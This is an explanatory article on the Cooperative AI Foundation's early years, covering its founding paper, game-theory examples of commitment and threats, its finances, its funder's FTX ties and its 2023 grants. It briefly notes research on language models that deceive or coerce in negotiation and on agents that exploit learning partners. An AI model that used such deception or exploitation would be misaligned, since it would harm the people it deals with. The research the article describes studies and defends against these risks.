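# The Cooperative AI Foundation in its early years, 2022 to 2023

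## What cooperative AI is and why a foundation was created for it

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a British charity that funds and organises research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cooperate with each other and with people. It started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit, and 2022 and 2023 were its first working years. Eight researchers, seven of them at the AI company DeepMind, had set out the idea behind it in a long paper for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

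### What AI research had left out

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defined the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper sorted situations by how far the parties' interests agree, from pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps all, to pure conflict, as in chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Mixed-motive settings fall between these, since everyone can gain by cooperating but each may be tempted not to.

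Pure conflict is rare even in simple theoretical games. If two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, two of the three can usually gain by joining forces, if only against the other one. Yet AI's famous multi-agent successes were in backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all contests with a winner and a loser. This is partly because such games are mathematically convenient. In a two-player game where one side wins exactly what the other loses, if both players choose strategies that limit their worst-case loss, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes the result an equilibrium. A computer can find such a strategy efficiently, and it guarantees a minimum result against any opponent.

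Dafoe and colleagues also used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to classify papers on multi-agent problems, then counted how often other researchers cited each kind. In machine learning and in reinforcement learning (training by reward), around 10–15% of multi-agent citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. The group calls this a rough proxy. Most of the citations in every field went to other kinds of work, so the figures are more direct evidence of too many conflict games than of too few mixed-motive ones. The list of celebrated results is probably better evidence. Dafoe and colleagues did see researchers turning to games of pure common interest, such as the card game Hanabi, but problems of trust and commitment hardly arise there. They also thought it wise to start early, because conventions are hard to change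 once many deployed systems rely on them.

Research on AI alignment tries to make a system's goals match what its human principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues describe this as a "vertical" problem between a principal and a machine, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one among several principals whose preferences all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. Tilli (2024), a CAIF staff member, points out in the post *Cooperative AI* that two groups may each have a perfectly aligned AI system and still end up with an outcome that is bad for both.

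### Four capabilities

The 2020 paper lists four things that cooperation needs, and self-driving cars illustrate each of them. Understanding means predicting what others will do from what they believe and want. For example, a car has to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed it. Communication means sharing information that others can read and trust. A car waiting in a narrow car park for another to pull out needs some way to show the drivers behind it why it has stopped. Larson, who co-wrote the paper, defines commitment in a later lecture, *Cooperative AI*, as the ability to make credible promises. A driver in heavy traffic may be happy to open a gap for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car will keep moving and not stay in the gap. Institutions are the norms and rules that drivers operate under, such as a congestion charge,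 which improves traffic for everyone but which no single driver could introduce.

Commitment deserves a closer look than the other capabilities because a few numbers can illustrate both the hope for the field and the main worry about it.

### The same power in two games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a failure to cooperate. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

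| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. More information would not help them, because they already know everything about the game. A bare promise to cooperate would not help either, because it does not change the payoffs.

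Now suppose A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. B can no longer get 5 by defecting. It gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates, and A also gets 3 instead of 1. The commitment has to be conditional, because if A had bound itself to cooperate whatever happened, B would have defected and taken 5, leaving A with nothing. B must also be able to see the commitment and believe it. Dafoe and colleagues note that an agent acting alone will usually find such conditional commitments hard to construct, because it must tie itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. People mostly use contracts to make them.

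Institutions can also bring about cooperation by changing the game. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* of another, and that each player permanently stops cooperating once the other defects. Steady cooperation yields an average total of 3/(1 − *p*), while defecting immediately yields 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation yields at least as much as defection whenever *p* is at least one half.

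In the second game, A and B each have 3, and A demands 2 from B. If B refuses, A can harm B, but A also loses something by doing so.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B pays | 5 | 1 |
| B refuses and A backs down | 3 | 3 |
| B refuses and A carries out the threat | 2 | 0 |

Without commitment, A's threat is not credible. Once B has refused, A does better by backing down (3) than by carrying out the threat (2). B can work this out, so B refuses and both keep what they had. But if A can bind itself to do the harm if and only if B refuses, B gets 1 by giving in and 0 by refusing, so B gives in. A has used the same device that solved the prisoner's dilemma, a visible and binding rule of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Here, the rule creates nothing and only moves 2 units from B to A. If B still refuses, out of pride or by mistake, they end up with a total of 2 instead of 6.

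The paper's own example of helpful commitment, the game of Chicken, shows that commitment can also do harm. Two drivers race towards each other, and if one can credibly commit to driving straight, the other does best to swerve and nobody crashes. In the paper's version, the committed driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5, whereas each would have got 1 if both had swerved. If both drivers commit at the same moment, they crash and each gets 0.

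### The dual-use objection and CAIF's reply

Research that makes AI systems better at cooperating may also make them better at extortion and deceit, an objection that Dafoe and colleagues raised themselves. An agent that understands others knows their weak points, and one that has learned to gain their trust can lie more effectively. Cooperation can also cause harm without any threat when the cooperating parties gain at the expense of outsiders, as when firms' pricing algorithms collude. Researchers cannot simply leave coercion out, because cooperation often depends on punishment.

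The paper answered with the hypothesis that large and widely spread gains in cooperative skill tend to raise welfare on balance. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay about evenly matched if they were before, while gains in cooperative skill add up. The paper also cited history, in which larger cooperative structures, from many-celled organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones. It presented the cancelling argument as strongest where coercion merely transfers wealth, and relied on deterrence for destructive threats. The second game shows how deterrence can fail. If B can also commit, and binds itself never to pay before it has seen A's commitment, the two new powers do not cancel, and A carries out the threat.

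The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) says it wants "differential progress", meaning faster advances in capabilities that raise social welfare across a wide range of environments than in capabilities that are equally useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. In a March 2022 seminar in the foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that CAIF could fulfil its mission only by concentrating on capabilities that robustly improve welfare and avoiding dangerously dual-use ones.

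Dafoe and colleagues suggested, as a question for research, that commitment devices requiring every party's consent may favour cooperation. The two games partly support this. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma would sign a contract to cooperate, because it raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3, whereas B would never sign the contract that makes A's threat credible. Other candidates that Dafoe and colleagues named include reputation systems, trusted mediators and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed. All of these can be misused. Two firms, for example, can both consent to fix prices at their customers' expense.

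Differential progress is a sensible rule for choosing among projects, but applying it requires a way to tell the good skills from the bad, and CAIF does not claim to have one. It describes cooperative intelligence as the skills required to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and concedes that a full definition will take further research. Clifton and Martin said that nobody can know whether progress is differential without a rigorous definition and a measure, and called their own attempt early-stage work. Tilli's preferred definition is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many kinds of partner and environment. This excludes the extortionist, but the difficulty then becomes how to measure welfare. The legal definition, in the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, covers any method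 of achieving or enhancing cooperation. A price-fixing algorithm would fit it, although the charity's objects separately require public benefit.

CAIF has not settled the question since. Its teaching material *Back-fire Risks* lists commitments, punishment mechanisms and theory of mind (the ability to model what others think) as dual-use. In a later call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, it asks researchers to investigate how far beneficial capabilities can be developed separately from harmful ones, if at all. The call also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. This distinction may prove more useful, because A's power to bind itself was the same in both games and only its use differed. Tilli offers another defence, that other developers are building these capabilities anyway and CAIF's role is to study and steer them. This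 defence is reasonable for research on measurement or risks, but weaker for any project that makes systems better at committing or persuading.

### The founding in 2021

On 4 May 2021 *Nature* published a commentary, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", by Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz and four of the 2020 paper's authors. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research and needs its own science, with help from fields such as law, psychology and economics. They considered this urgent because AI systems that interact quickly with each other and with people would soon be common on roads and in financial markets.

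The commentary also announced the foundation and its $15 million, which was to come from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the center became Polaris Ventures in July 2022. It is now Macroscopic Ventures. In a three-sentence explanation on the Cooperative AI Foundation's first website, the funder described itself as a Swiss nonprofit that enables and coordinates research on improving the quality of life of future generations, and said that it supported the foundation's mission. It did not say why it had picked cooperation over other problems in AI, so the case for the funding has to be found in the paper and the commentary. GovAI, the research centre that Allan Dafoe founded, says on its page for *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper led to the foundation's creation.

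No legal body yet existed to receive a grant. An early version of the Cooperative AI Foundation's site still described it as "forthcoming" and listed five prospective trustees, three of whom had signed the commentary. The foundation was incorporated eight weeks later, on 30 June 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)*. It is a company limited by guarantee, a usual form for British charities, and has no shareholders. It did not become a registered charity until 12 December 2022.

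### The mission and the tests for research

CAIF's stated purpose is supporting research to "improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all". The 2021 wording ended with "all humanity". CAIF explains each phrase, and some of the explanations narrow the statement's meaning considerably.

Supporting research includes academic grants, workshops, prizes, teaching tools and help for students. To count as an improvement, a change has to be long-term, over the next 10 to 20 years or more, and unlikely to have happened without CAIF's support. Advanced AI means today's best systems, the powerful ones that CAIF expects within the same 10 to 20 years, and the networks of people and organisations around them. CAIF uses "the benefit of all" to acknowledge that some advances in the field may not be good for everyone, and that it must take different perspectives and values into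 account.

CAIF judges projects by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, three criteria common among philanthropic funders. Work is important if it is likely to contribute much to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for everyone's benefit, so a result that matters greatly within its own discipline may not qualify. Work is neglected if nobody else would do it anyway, which counts against problems that several groups are racing to solve, however prestigious. Work is tractable if progress in the area is feasible. CAIF also wants to leave room for curiosity and luck, because scientific progress is hard to predict.

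These tests are harder to apply than to state because neglectedness depends on a guess about what would have happened without the grant, and importance depends on a contribution to something CAIF has yet to define fully. With a horizon of 10 to 20 years, most of the results could not be known by the end of 2023. By the time of CAIF's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), the trustees had widened the mission to "research and practice", and they wrote that priorities for progress in the field were "still in formation".

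## Funding, trustees and staff

Once CAIF was a registered charity, the law required it to have its accounts audited. The accounts cover three periods up to the end of 2023, one of them only six months long because CAIF moved the end of its financial year from June to December. The 2022 figures below come from its accounts to December 2022, and the 2023 figures from its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*.

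| Period | Income | Spending | Cash at the end | Average employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to 30 June 2022 | £418,725 | £292,021 | £128,175 | 2 |
| Six months to 31 December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £201,436 | 3 |
| Year to 31 December 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £3,605,905 | 5 |

The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* has the same figures, rounded, but starts with the period ending in December 2022. Anyone who looks only at the public register will miss CAIF's first year and may mistake six months of income and spending for a full year's.

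### Income that had not arrived and grants not yet paid

The table shows CAIF with much more income than spending in late 2022, but most of that income had not yet arrived. CAIF counts a grant as income once it is entitled to the money, will probably receive it and can measure the amount. Only about £160,000 of the £2.42 million reached the bank in the six months to the end of December, when donors still owed about £2.26 million.

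CAIF records a grant as spending in the year it makes the offer, unless the offer has conditions, in which case it records the grant when the recipient meets them. If CAIF offers a university £300,000 over three years without conditions, the full amount counts as spending in the first year, even if the university has received only a third of it. New grants made up 77% of the 2023 total, so that total mainly measures what CAIF promised that year.

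CAIF ran a deficit of £374,531 in 2023, but its cash grew by £3.4 million because it collected £2.25 million owed from the year before and the amount it owed to others rose by £1.53 million. At the end of the year it had £3.6 million in cash and £1.54 million in liabilities, nearly all of them recorded as "accruals and deferred income". These were probably mostly grants that CAIF had promised but not yet paid. About £2.08 million was left after liabilities, which is a better guide than the cash figure to what CAIF could still commit.

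The trustees aimed to hold at least three months of general operating costs in reserve, which they estimated at about £25,000. This estimate was too low, because everything except the grants themselves cost £533,680 in 2023, or about £133,000 a quarter, and staff alone cost about £41,000 a quarter. A year later the trustees raised the estimate to £150,000. The mistake did no harm, because CAIF held far more than either amount.

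CAIF kept its reserves in cash rather than in interest-bearing accounts. Each percentage point of interest on £3.6 million would have earned £36,000 a year, more than a fifth of the 2023 staff bill. CAIF lost £75,637 on foreign currency in 2023, more than the £49,818 it spent on legal and professional fees. A charity that holds dollars and reports in pounds can expect such a loss in a year when the pound rises. Some of the loss may have mattered little in practice, since most of the new grants went to American universities.

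### One donor

In 2021, the foundation's first website called the $15 million an "initial" commitment. The trustees' report for 2023 instead lists a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures, as the funder was by then known. The 2024 report gives the same commitment as $11.4 million.

The trustees do not explain how this relates to the $15 million, but the lower figure is not evidence of a cut. CAIF had already recorded about £2.84 million in grant income before 2023, roughly $3.5 million at the exchange rates of the time. Added to the lower figure, that makes almost exactly $15 million. The lower figure may therefore be the rest of the $15 million, if all the earlier income came from the same funder and the four years began in 2023, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

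Polaris provided £1,948,409 in 2023, which was 99% of CAIF's income. Having one generous donor helped the new charity offer universities grants that ran for several years, and it reported no spending on fundraising from 2022 to 2024. But at the 2023 rate of spending, its £2.08 million in net reserves would have lasted less than 11 months. If it had made no new grants, the same money would have paid for staff, events and administration for nearly four years. Without Polaris, CAIF would probably have survived for some time but soon made few grants.

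The trustees planned to present cooperative AI to other funders as an opportunity and to explore sharing costs with them. This had not changed CAIF's finances by the end of 2024. Grants still made up more than 99% of its income, and that year's instalment from the same donor was $3.0 million.

The funder's later profile helps explain its choice of cause. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, titled with the funder's present name, lists its focus areas as existential risks from conflict, catastrophic misuse of AI and the welfare of AI systems, and gives cooperative AI as an example of work on conflict. The funder made about $30 million in grants in 2025, so CAIF is one of several organisations it supports.

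### The funder's wealth and FTX

In February 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the source of Polaris's money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, had filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and its customers could not access their assets. Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of Polaris and a CAIF trustee, had been one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to FTX, and then FTX's chief of staff.

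The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises the newspaper's account. FTX offered early employees its digital token, FTT, for 5 cents, weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of salary as 11.2 million tokens, which FTX sent to the Swiss charity as a grant at Donnelly's request. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens while Donnelly still worked at FTX.

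According to the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPotato, the newspaper also cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that most of Polaris's wealth came from these tokens and that about $30 million of its $150 million in assets was stuck on FTX. At their opening price of $1, the tokens were worth only $11.2 million, so the rest of the $150 million must have come from later price rises, investment gains or other gifts.

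Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, replied that the tokens were unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds". According to *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, published by Halperin's own firm, Mintz, Donnelly had done nothing wrong and nobody had accused Donnelly of misconduct. Halperin also said that Donnelly had intended since joining Alameda in 2017 to give part of the income to charity. This reply is strong on who owned the tokens but does not address their price, which made the gift so large. At $1 a token, the same salary would have bought 562,000 tokens instead of 11.2 million. However, FTX also made the offer to other early employees, and nobody could be sure before trading began that the token would succeed.

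No lawsuit against Polaris over the tokens has come to light, nor has any settlement with the FTX estate. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026), a US bankruptcy court has since sided with another former FTX employee, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who wanted $650,000 in bonus pay to go to the nonprofit 1Day Sooner. The trust that recovers money for FTX's creditors appealed. That dispute was about a payment still to come out of the bankruptcy, so it has little bearing on tokens that FTX handed over years before it failed.

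These accounts concern Polaris, CAIF's funder. They contain no allegations of wrongdoing by CAIF, which did not exist when Polaris received the tokens, and they do not trace token money to a particular payment. Still, if most of Polaris's wealth came from FTT, much of what CAIF has spent probably did too.

The collapse also put CAIF at some risk. At the end of 2022, weeks after FTX's bankruptcy filing, 92% of CAIF's net assets were funds it had not yet received. Polaris presumably owed most of this money, and a fifth of Polaris's assets were inaccessible. CAIF received the money during 2023, but having several donors would have reduced the risk.

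### The trustees and their other posts

At the end of 2023, the board still consisted of the five founding trustees, with Allan Dafoe as chair. His profile at CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, lists him as head of DeepMind's long-term strategy and governance team and as president of GovAI. Dario Amodei was chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz was chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Gillian Hadfield worked at the University of Toronto, where the Schwartz Reisman Institute studies technology and society. Donnelly linked the board to the donor.

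Three of the five trustees held senior posts at companies that develop AI. One of them ran Anthropic. According to the EA Forum, CAIF's main donor, Polaris, took part in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds under its earlier name. The rounds raised $124 million and $580 million, and Bankman-Fried led the larger one. Another CAIF trustee had co-founded Polaris.

These ties could create conflicts of interest. Research on how AI systems fail when they interact might lead to rules that cost Anthropic, DeepMind or Microsoft money, and an investor in Anthropic could lose money too. But a foundation that wants to influence advanced AI has good reason to involve people who know what the leading companies are building. The trustees received no pay and claimed no expenses, and none of the 2023 grants went to Anthropic, DeepMind, Microsoft or the University of Toronto. The Charity Commission lists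 CAIF's policy on trustees' conflicts of interest only by title, so outsiders cannot tell how the board applied it to decisions about AI companies.

CAIF states in its 2023 accounts that it entered into no related-party transactions that year. A related party is, roughly, a person or body close enough to a charity to influence its dealings. The auditors checked whether the disclosures were complete. The statement can be consistent with the £1.9 million from an organisation that a trustee had co-founded, because FRS 102, the accounting standard CAIF follows, does not treat two organisations as related merely because they share a director. The statement is useful evidence about payments to trustees and their businesses, but it does not mean that the board had no ties to the donor.

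### A small staff and a change of leadership

Lewis Hammond ran CAIF as acting executive director, alongside a chief operating officer, A. Bradbury. Hammond had been a 2021 fellow of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which CAIF's funder also supports. CAIF averaged three employees in late 2022, too few to do everything it had planned, and by December it had put its online seminars and a workshop on hold.

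Bradbury left in the middle of 2023. The accounts to December 2022 give the resignation date as 16 June 2023, but the report for 2023 gives May. One date may be the last working day and the other the formal resignation, but CAIF does not explain this. The trustees used the departure to rearrange the leadership. David Norman started as managing director in November 2023, and Hammond became research director. They now lead CAIF jointly, sharing responsibility for activities, finances and risk, and work with the board on priorities and the budget.

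CAIF went five or six months without a senior manager for operations, in a year when it held its first retreat and summer school and rebuilt its grant process. It hired a people and operations manager and a program manager in 2023, but had not filled a partnerships and events post by December.

Staff cost £165,473 in 2023, including pensions and social security, or about £33,000 for each of five employees. This average suggests that some worked part-time or for only part of the year. Nobody earned more than £60,000. In 2024, with Norman in post for the full year and an average of six employees, staff costs rose to £381,545, and one employee earned between £90,001 and £100,000.

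### The board after 2024

The trustees had planned to recruit new members in 2024, but the first joined in 2025. Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025. On 15 May, Hadfield took over from Dafoe as chair, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital affairs minister, joined the board. On 6 June, Donnelly resigned and Jesse Clifton, a speaker in the March 2022 seminar, became a trustee.

CAIF's 2024 report, which the board approved in July 2025, gives no reasons for the departures. The board lost both the donor's co-founder and the head of a company in which the donor had invested, but links to AI developers remained. Horvitz stayed on the board, and the report gives no resignation date for Dafoe, whom GovAI now lists as a senior director at Google DeepMind. CAIF's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* later announced another trustee from Google DeepMind. Graepel had helped write both papers that launched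 the field and had worked on AlphaGo, the system that mastered the board game Go.

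## Research grants

CAIF chose its first two research awards in 2021, before it was ready to take applications. Both helped new university groups get started. CAIF gave $500,000 to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon University, according to its *Announcements*. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, as CAIF's funder was then known, gave the lab another $3 million directly, so CAIF supplied a seventh of the combined $3.5 million.

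FOCAL develops game theory for advanced AI agents. Ordinary game theory deals with people or firms, who cannot read each other's minds, whereas one program may be able to inspect another's code. This could make the conditional commitments described earlier much easier to check. Conitzer and Oesterheld presented the subject at AAAI, a large general AI conference, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023). The lab also runs workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme.

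CAIF's other early award allowed Christian Schroeder de Witt to join Jakob Foerster's new lab at Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher. CAIF announced the award as $200,000 and gives the final amount as £166,370 in its published list of grants (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). Foerster's group studies agents that take account of how other agents learn and may try to influence that learning.

### From a near-pause to £1.8 million

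The Cooperative AI Foundation recorded £241,779 in grants in the year to June 2022, but only £12,750 in the following six months, according to its accounts. At the end of 2022 it was still working on its first grant round. Grants totalled £1,811,577 in 2023, nearly twice the target of $1.18 million (about £930,000).

The table compares the Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts for 2023 with the amounts in its published list.

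| Recipient | 2023 accounts | Published award | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | £392,695 | $500,000 | How people judge helping and hindering |
| Carnegie Mellon University | £308,855 | $500,000, from 2021 | FOCAL |
| Harvard College | £293,158 | $140,000 and $233,264 | Leader-follower games; combining people's preferences |
| Cornell University | £194,277 | $123,682 | Intention |
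| University of California | £176,713 | Half of $450,000 | Negotiation by language models |
| University of Washington | £176,713 | Half of $450,000 | The same project |
| University of Bonn | £149,122 | €172,000 | Spontaneous cooperation in large groups |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | £110,044 | $134,175 | The Melting Pot contest |
| Akbir Khan | £10,000 | £10,000 | Influencing other learners |

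Most of the entries match the published awards at about $1.27 or €1.15 to the pound, but two do not. The Cornell entry comes to about $247,400, almost exactly twice the published award, and CAIF does not explain the difference. The project was due to run for two years, from 2023 to 2025, and the published amount may cover only one of them. Alternatively, CAIF may have counted the grant twice in its accounts.

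CAIF's list contains no new award to Carnegie Mellon in 2023, so that entry probably belongs to the 2021 award. The grants recorded in the year to June 2022 support this. Subtracting the Oxford award from them leaves about £75,000, or roughly $100,000 at the exchange rates of the time. Adding the 2023 entry, worth about $393,000, would bring FOCAL's total close to $500,000. If this inference from the arithmetic is right, about a sixth of the 2023 total came from the 2021 award, and CAIF's new grants that year were about £1.5 million, still well above the target.

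### Influencing a partner that is still learning

An ordinary learning agent looks for the best response to whatever its partner is doing now. Two such agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually learn to defect every time. Opponent shaping is one possible way to avoid this. The agent takes into account that its partner is also learning, and acts to change what the partner learns.

Khan, a researcher at University College London, used CAIF's smallest grant of the year to test whether opponent shaping works beyond very simple games. Khan, Willi and colleagues built an agent called Shaper, which they describe in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023). Foerster, whose lab CAIF had supported in 2021, was a co-author.

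Shaper trains in long trials, each made up of many episodes of a game. After every episode, the partner adjusts its strategy to increase its own reward. Shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all the episodes, so it can learn to accept early losses that make the partner behave better later. To do this, it must remember what happened within an episode, so that it can reward or punish the partner, and how the partner has changed between episodes. An earlier method, M-FOS, used two separate policies for this, while Shaper uses a single network that keeps its memory until the trial ends.

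The main test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which agents move around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two agents meet, their coins determine how they play. An agent with one cooperate coin and three defect coins, for example, has a 25% chance of cooperating. The table compares games between two ordinary learners and games between Shaper and an ordinary learner. Results for the plain game are rewards per step, and the others are per episode.

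| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 5.56 and 5.56 | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Plain repeated prisoner's dilemma | −2.0 and −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| CoinGame | 0.47 and 0.26 | 4.63 | −3.35 |

On the grid, both sides earned roughly four times as much as two ordinary learners. Shaper picked up most of the coins early in the trial, especially the defect coins. This left its partner with mostly cooperate coins, so the partner learned that cooperating was rewarded. M-FOS, the older method, earned 15.49 for itself and 23.88 for its partner. The partner did slightly better than it did with Shaper, but the pair earned less in total.

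In the plain game, Shaper exploited its partner, leaving it worse off than if both had always defected. The players' total reward still rose from −4.0 to −2.9, so anyone who measured cooperation by that total alone would count this extortion as progress.

Better memory also helped Shaper exploit other agents. In one test, the partner stopped learning after two episodes, so there was no learning left to shape. The full agent detected this and exploited it, scoring −0.8 to the partner's −2.0. Without memory of earlier episodes, Shaper scored −1.25 to the partner's −1.75.

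The CoinGame result is weaker evidence. In that game, agents earn points for any coin they collect, but a player loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Khan and colleagues found that an experienced agent could grab the coins before a beginner reached them, which kept the beginner from learning. An agent with almost no memory did as well as Shaper, because the positions on the board often revealed what the players had just done. Khan and colleagues concluded that this popular test is a poor measure of shaping.

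CAIF describes opponent shaping as a way to avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone. The grid results support this, but in the plain game the same method can benefit the shaper at its partner's expense. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that shaping can be used for good or ill. When two Shaper agents met on the grid without further training, they averaged 16.48, about three times what ordinary learners earned. This is encouraging, but it covers one game and five runs, and neither agent was adapting its training to the other.

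### Combining many people's preferences

Ariel Procaccia's project at Harvard asked how an AI system should act for a group of people who want different things. A policy here is a rule that determines what the system does in every situation. Suppose that two policies have these values for two people, Ana and Ben:

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
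| Policy Q | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Adding the values favours P, while multiplying them favours Q, because a product falls sharply when anyone gets very little. Economists use the term Nash welfare for rules based on the product.

Another problem with the sum is that the winner depends on the units. If Ben's values double to 2 and 8, the sums become 11 and 12, and Q wins, even though Ben's preferences have not changed. This matters because a system that learns what Ben wants by watching Ben's behaviour can discover which policies Ben prefers, but not the "true" size of the numbers. With the product, Q still wins after the doubling, by 32 to 18, but the result depends on where zero lies. If Ben's original values each rise by 10, P wins by 99 to 56.

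CAIF's summary of the project presents both voting and Nash welfare as ways to avoid the difficulty of comparing people's preferences. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) is stricter and calls for a rule whose result does not depend on the units or zero point of anyone's preference scores. It represents each policy by how often it would lead to each action in each situation, so that all the possible policies fill a many-sided solid. A person's ranking of a policy is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies that person likes less. Rescaling the person's scores does not change this share.

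They prove that there is always a policy that everyone prefers to at least 1/*e* (about 37%) of all possible policies, however many people are involved. In the proof, each person's preferences divide the solid with a flat cut through its centre of gravity, and by Grünbaum's inequality, each side of such a cut contains at least 1/*e* of the volume.

No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose three people each want to avoid a different one of three actions. Whatever mix of actions the system chooses, someone gets the action they want to avoid at least a third of the time, and that person prefers the chosen mix to at most 4/9 (44%) of all mixes. With more people and actions, the limit falls towards 37%.

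Beating 37% of possible policies is a weak guarantee, since many of them may be senseless, and the centre of gravity ignores what people want. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that searches for the highest share it can guarantee to everyone. It tries a share, works out the value each person would need, checks whether one policy can meet all these needs, and then raises or lowers the share. Other voting rules are harder to compute. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can reliably come close to finding the policy that is the outright favourite of the most people.

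In a simulation, a system could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time, and people cared about different warehouses. When five people each cared about one, adding up rewards produced a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means perfect equality. The new algorithm lowered the index to 0.02 and raised Nash welfare from 0.05 to 0.54. When ten people cared about random sets of warehouses, the Gini index fell from 0.20 to 0.06. Nash welfare rose only from 0.57 to 0.65, and with ten simulated cases that difference could be due to chance.

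The comparison puts the summing rule at some disadvantage, because the simulation was designed to give people rewards on very different scales. Putting everyone's rewards on a common scale before adding them would probably have narrowed the gap. The simulation was also small, with 243 possible states, and the method assumes the system has already learned everyone's preferences accurately.

### The other projects of 2023

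Two of the projects deal with how agents, or people, understand what others are trying to do. Joseph Halpern's project at Cornell seeks a workable definition of intention, including shared intention. When two people carry a table together, each intends to lift and must also believe that the other does. The project also looks at how agents could signal their intentions, and reward or punish each other according to how reliable the signals prove. Without a penalty for false signals, other agents would have little reason to trust one that gains by lying.

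Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford study how people decide whether one agent has helped or hindered another. Their method compares what happened with a simulation of what would have happened otherwise. If an agent moves a box out of another's path, for example, the model simulates whether the other would have reached its goal with the box still there. They expect people's judgements to depend on both this causal role and what the action reveals about the agent's intentions. The Shaper results show that total reward can't be used to tell helping from exploiting, a problem this work could help with.

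Wolfram Barfuss in Bonn studies when large groups learn to cooperate without being designed to. The usual model is a public goods game. Suppose ten players have £1 each, and the game doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. A player who contributes £1 gets only 20p of it back, but if everyone contributes, everyone ends up with £2. In December 2024 CAIF listed an article from the project, *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, as forthcoming in the journal *PNAS*.

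Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard worked on games in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others respond. The leader may be one of the agents or the designer of the game, as when a government sets a tax and firms adapt to it. Such games are hard to learn because the followers must find a new best response each time the leader changes its strategy. The project aimed to find commitments that make others cooperate, though a leader could also commit to a threat.

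Natasha Jaques at the University of Washington and Sergey Levine at Berkeley are building tests of how language models negotiate, deceive, model other agents and reason about morality in conversations with people. Part of the aim is to defend against models that can deceive or coerce. Theirs was the only project in the 2023 accounts that CAIF describes as about language models. Both 2024–2026 projects on CAIF's list, at the universities of Michigan and Washington, include language models.

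### How CAIF chose projects after its 2023 reform

CAIF rebuilt its grant process in 2023, but the first call under the new system went out only at the end of that year. It probably chose most of the projects above under the older process. The new one had four deadlines a year and several stages:

1. CAIF's technical staff reviewed each full proposal and decided which should go further.
2. Outside experts reviewed those proposals.
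3. A grantmaking committee, which included senior researchers from outside CAIF, recommended acceptance or rejection.
4. The trustees decided on grants above £200,000, and CAIF's two directors decided on smaller ones.

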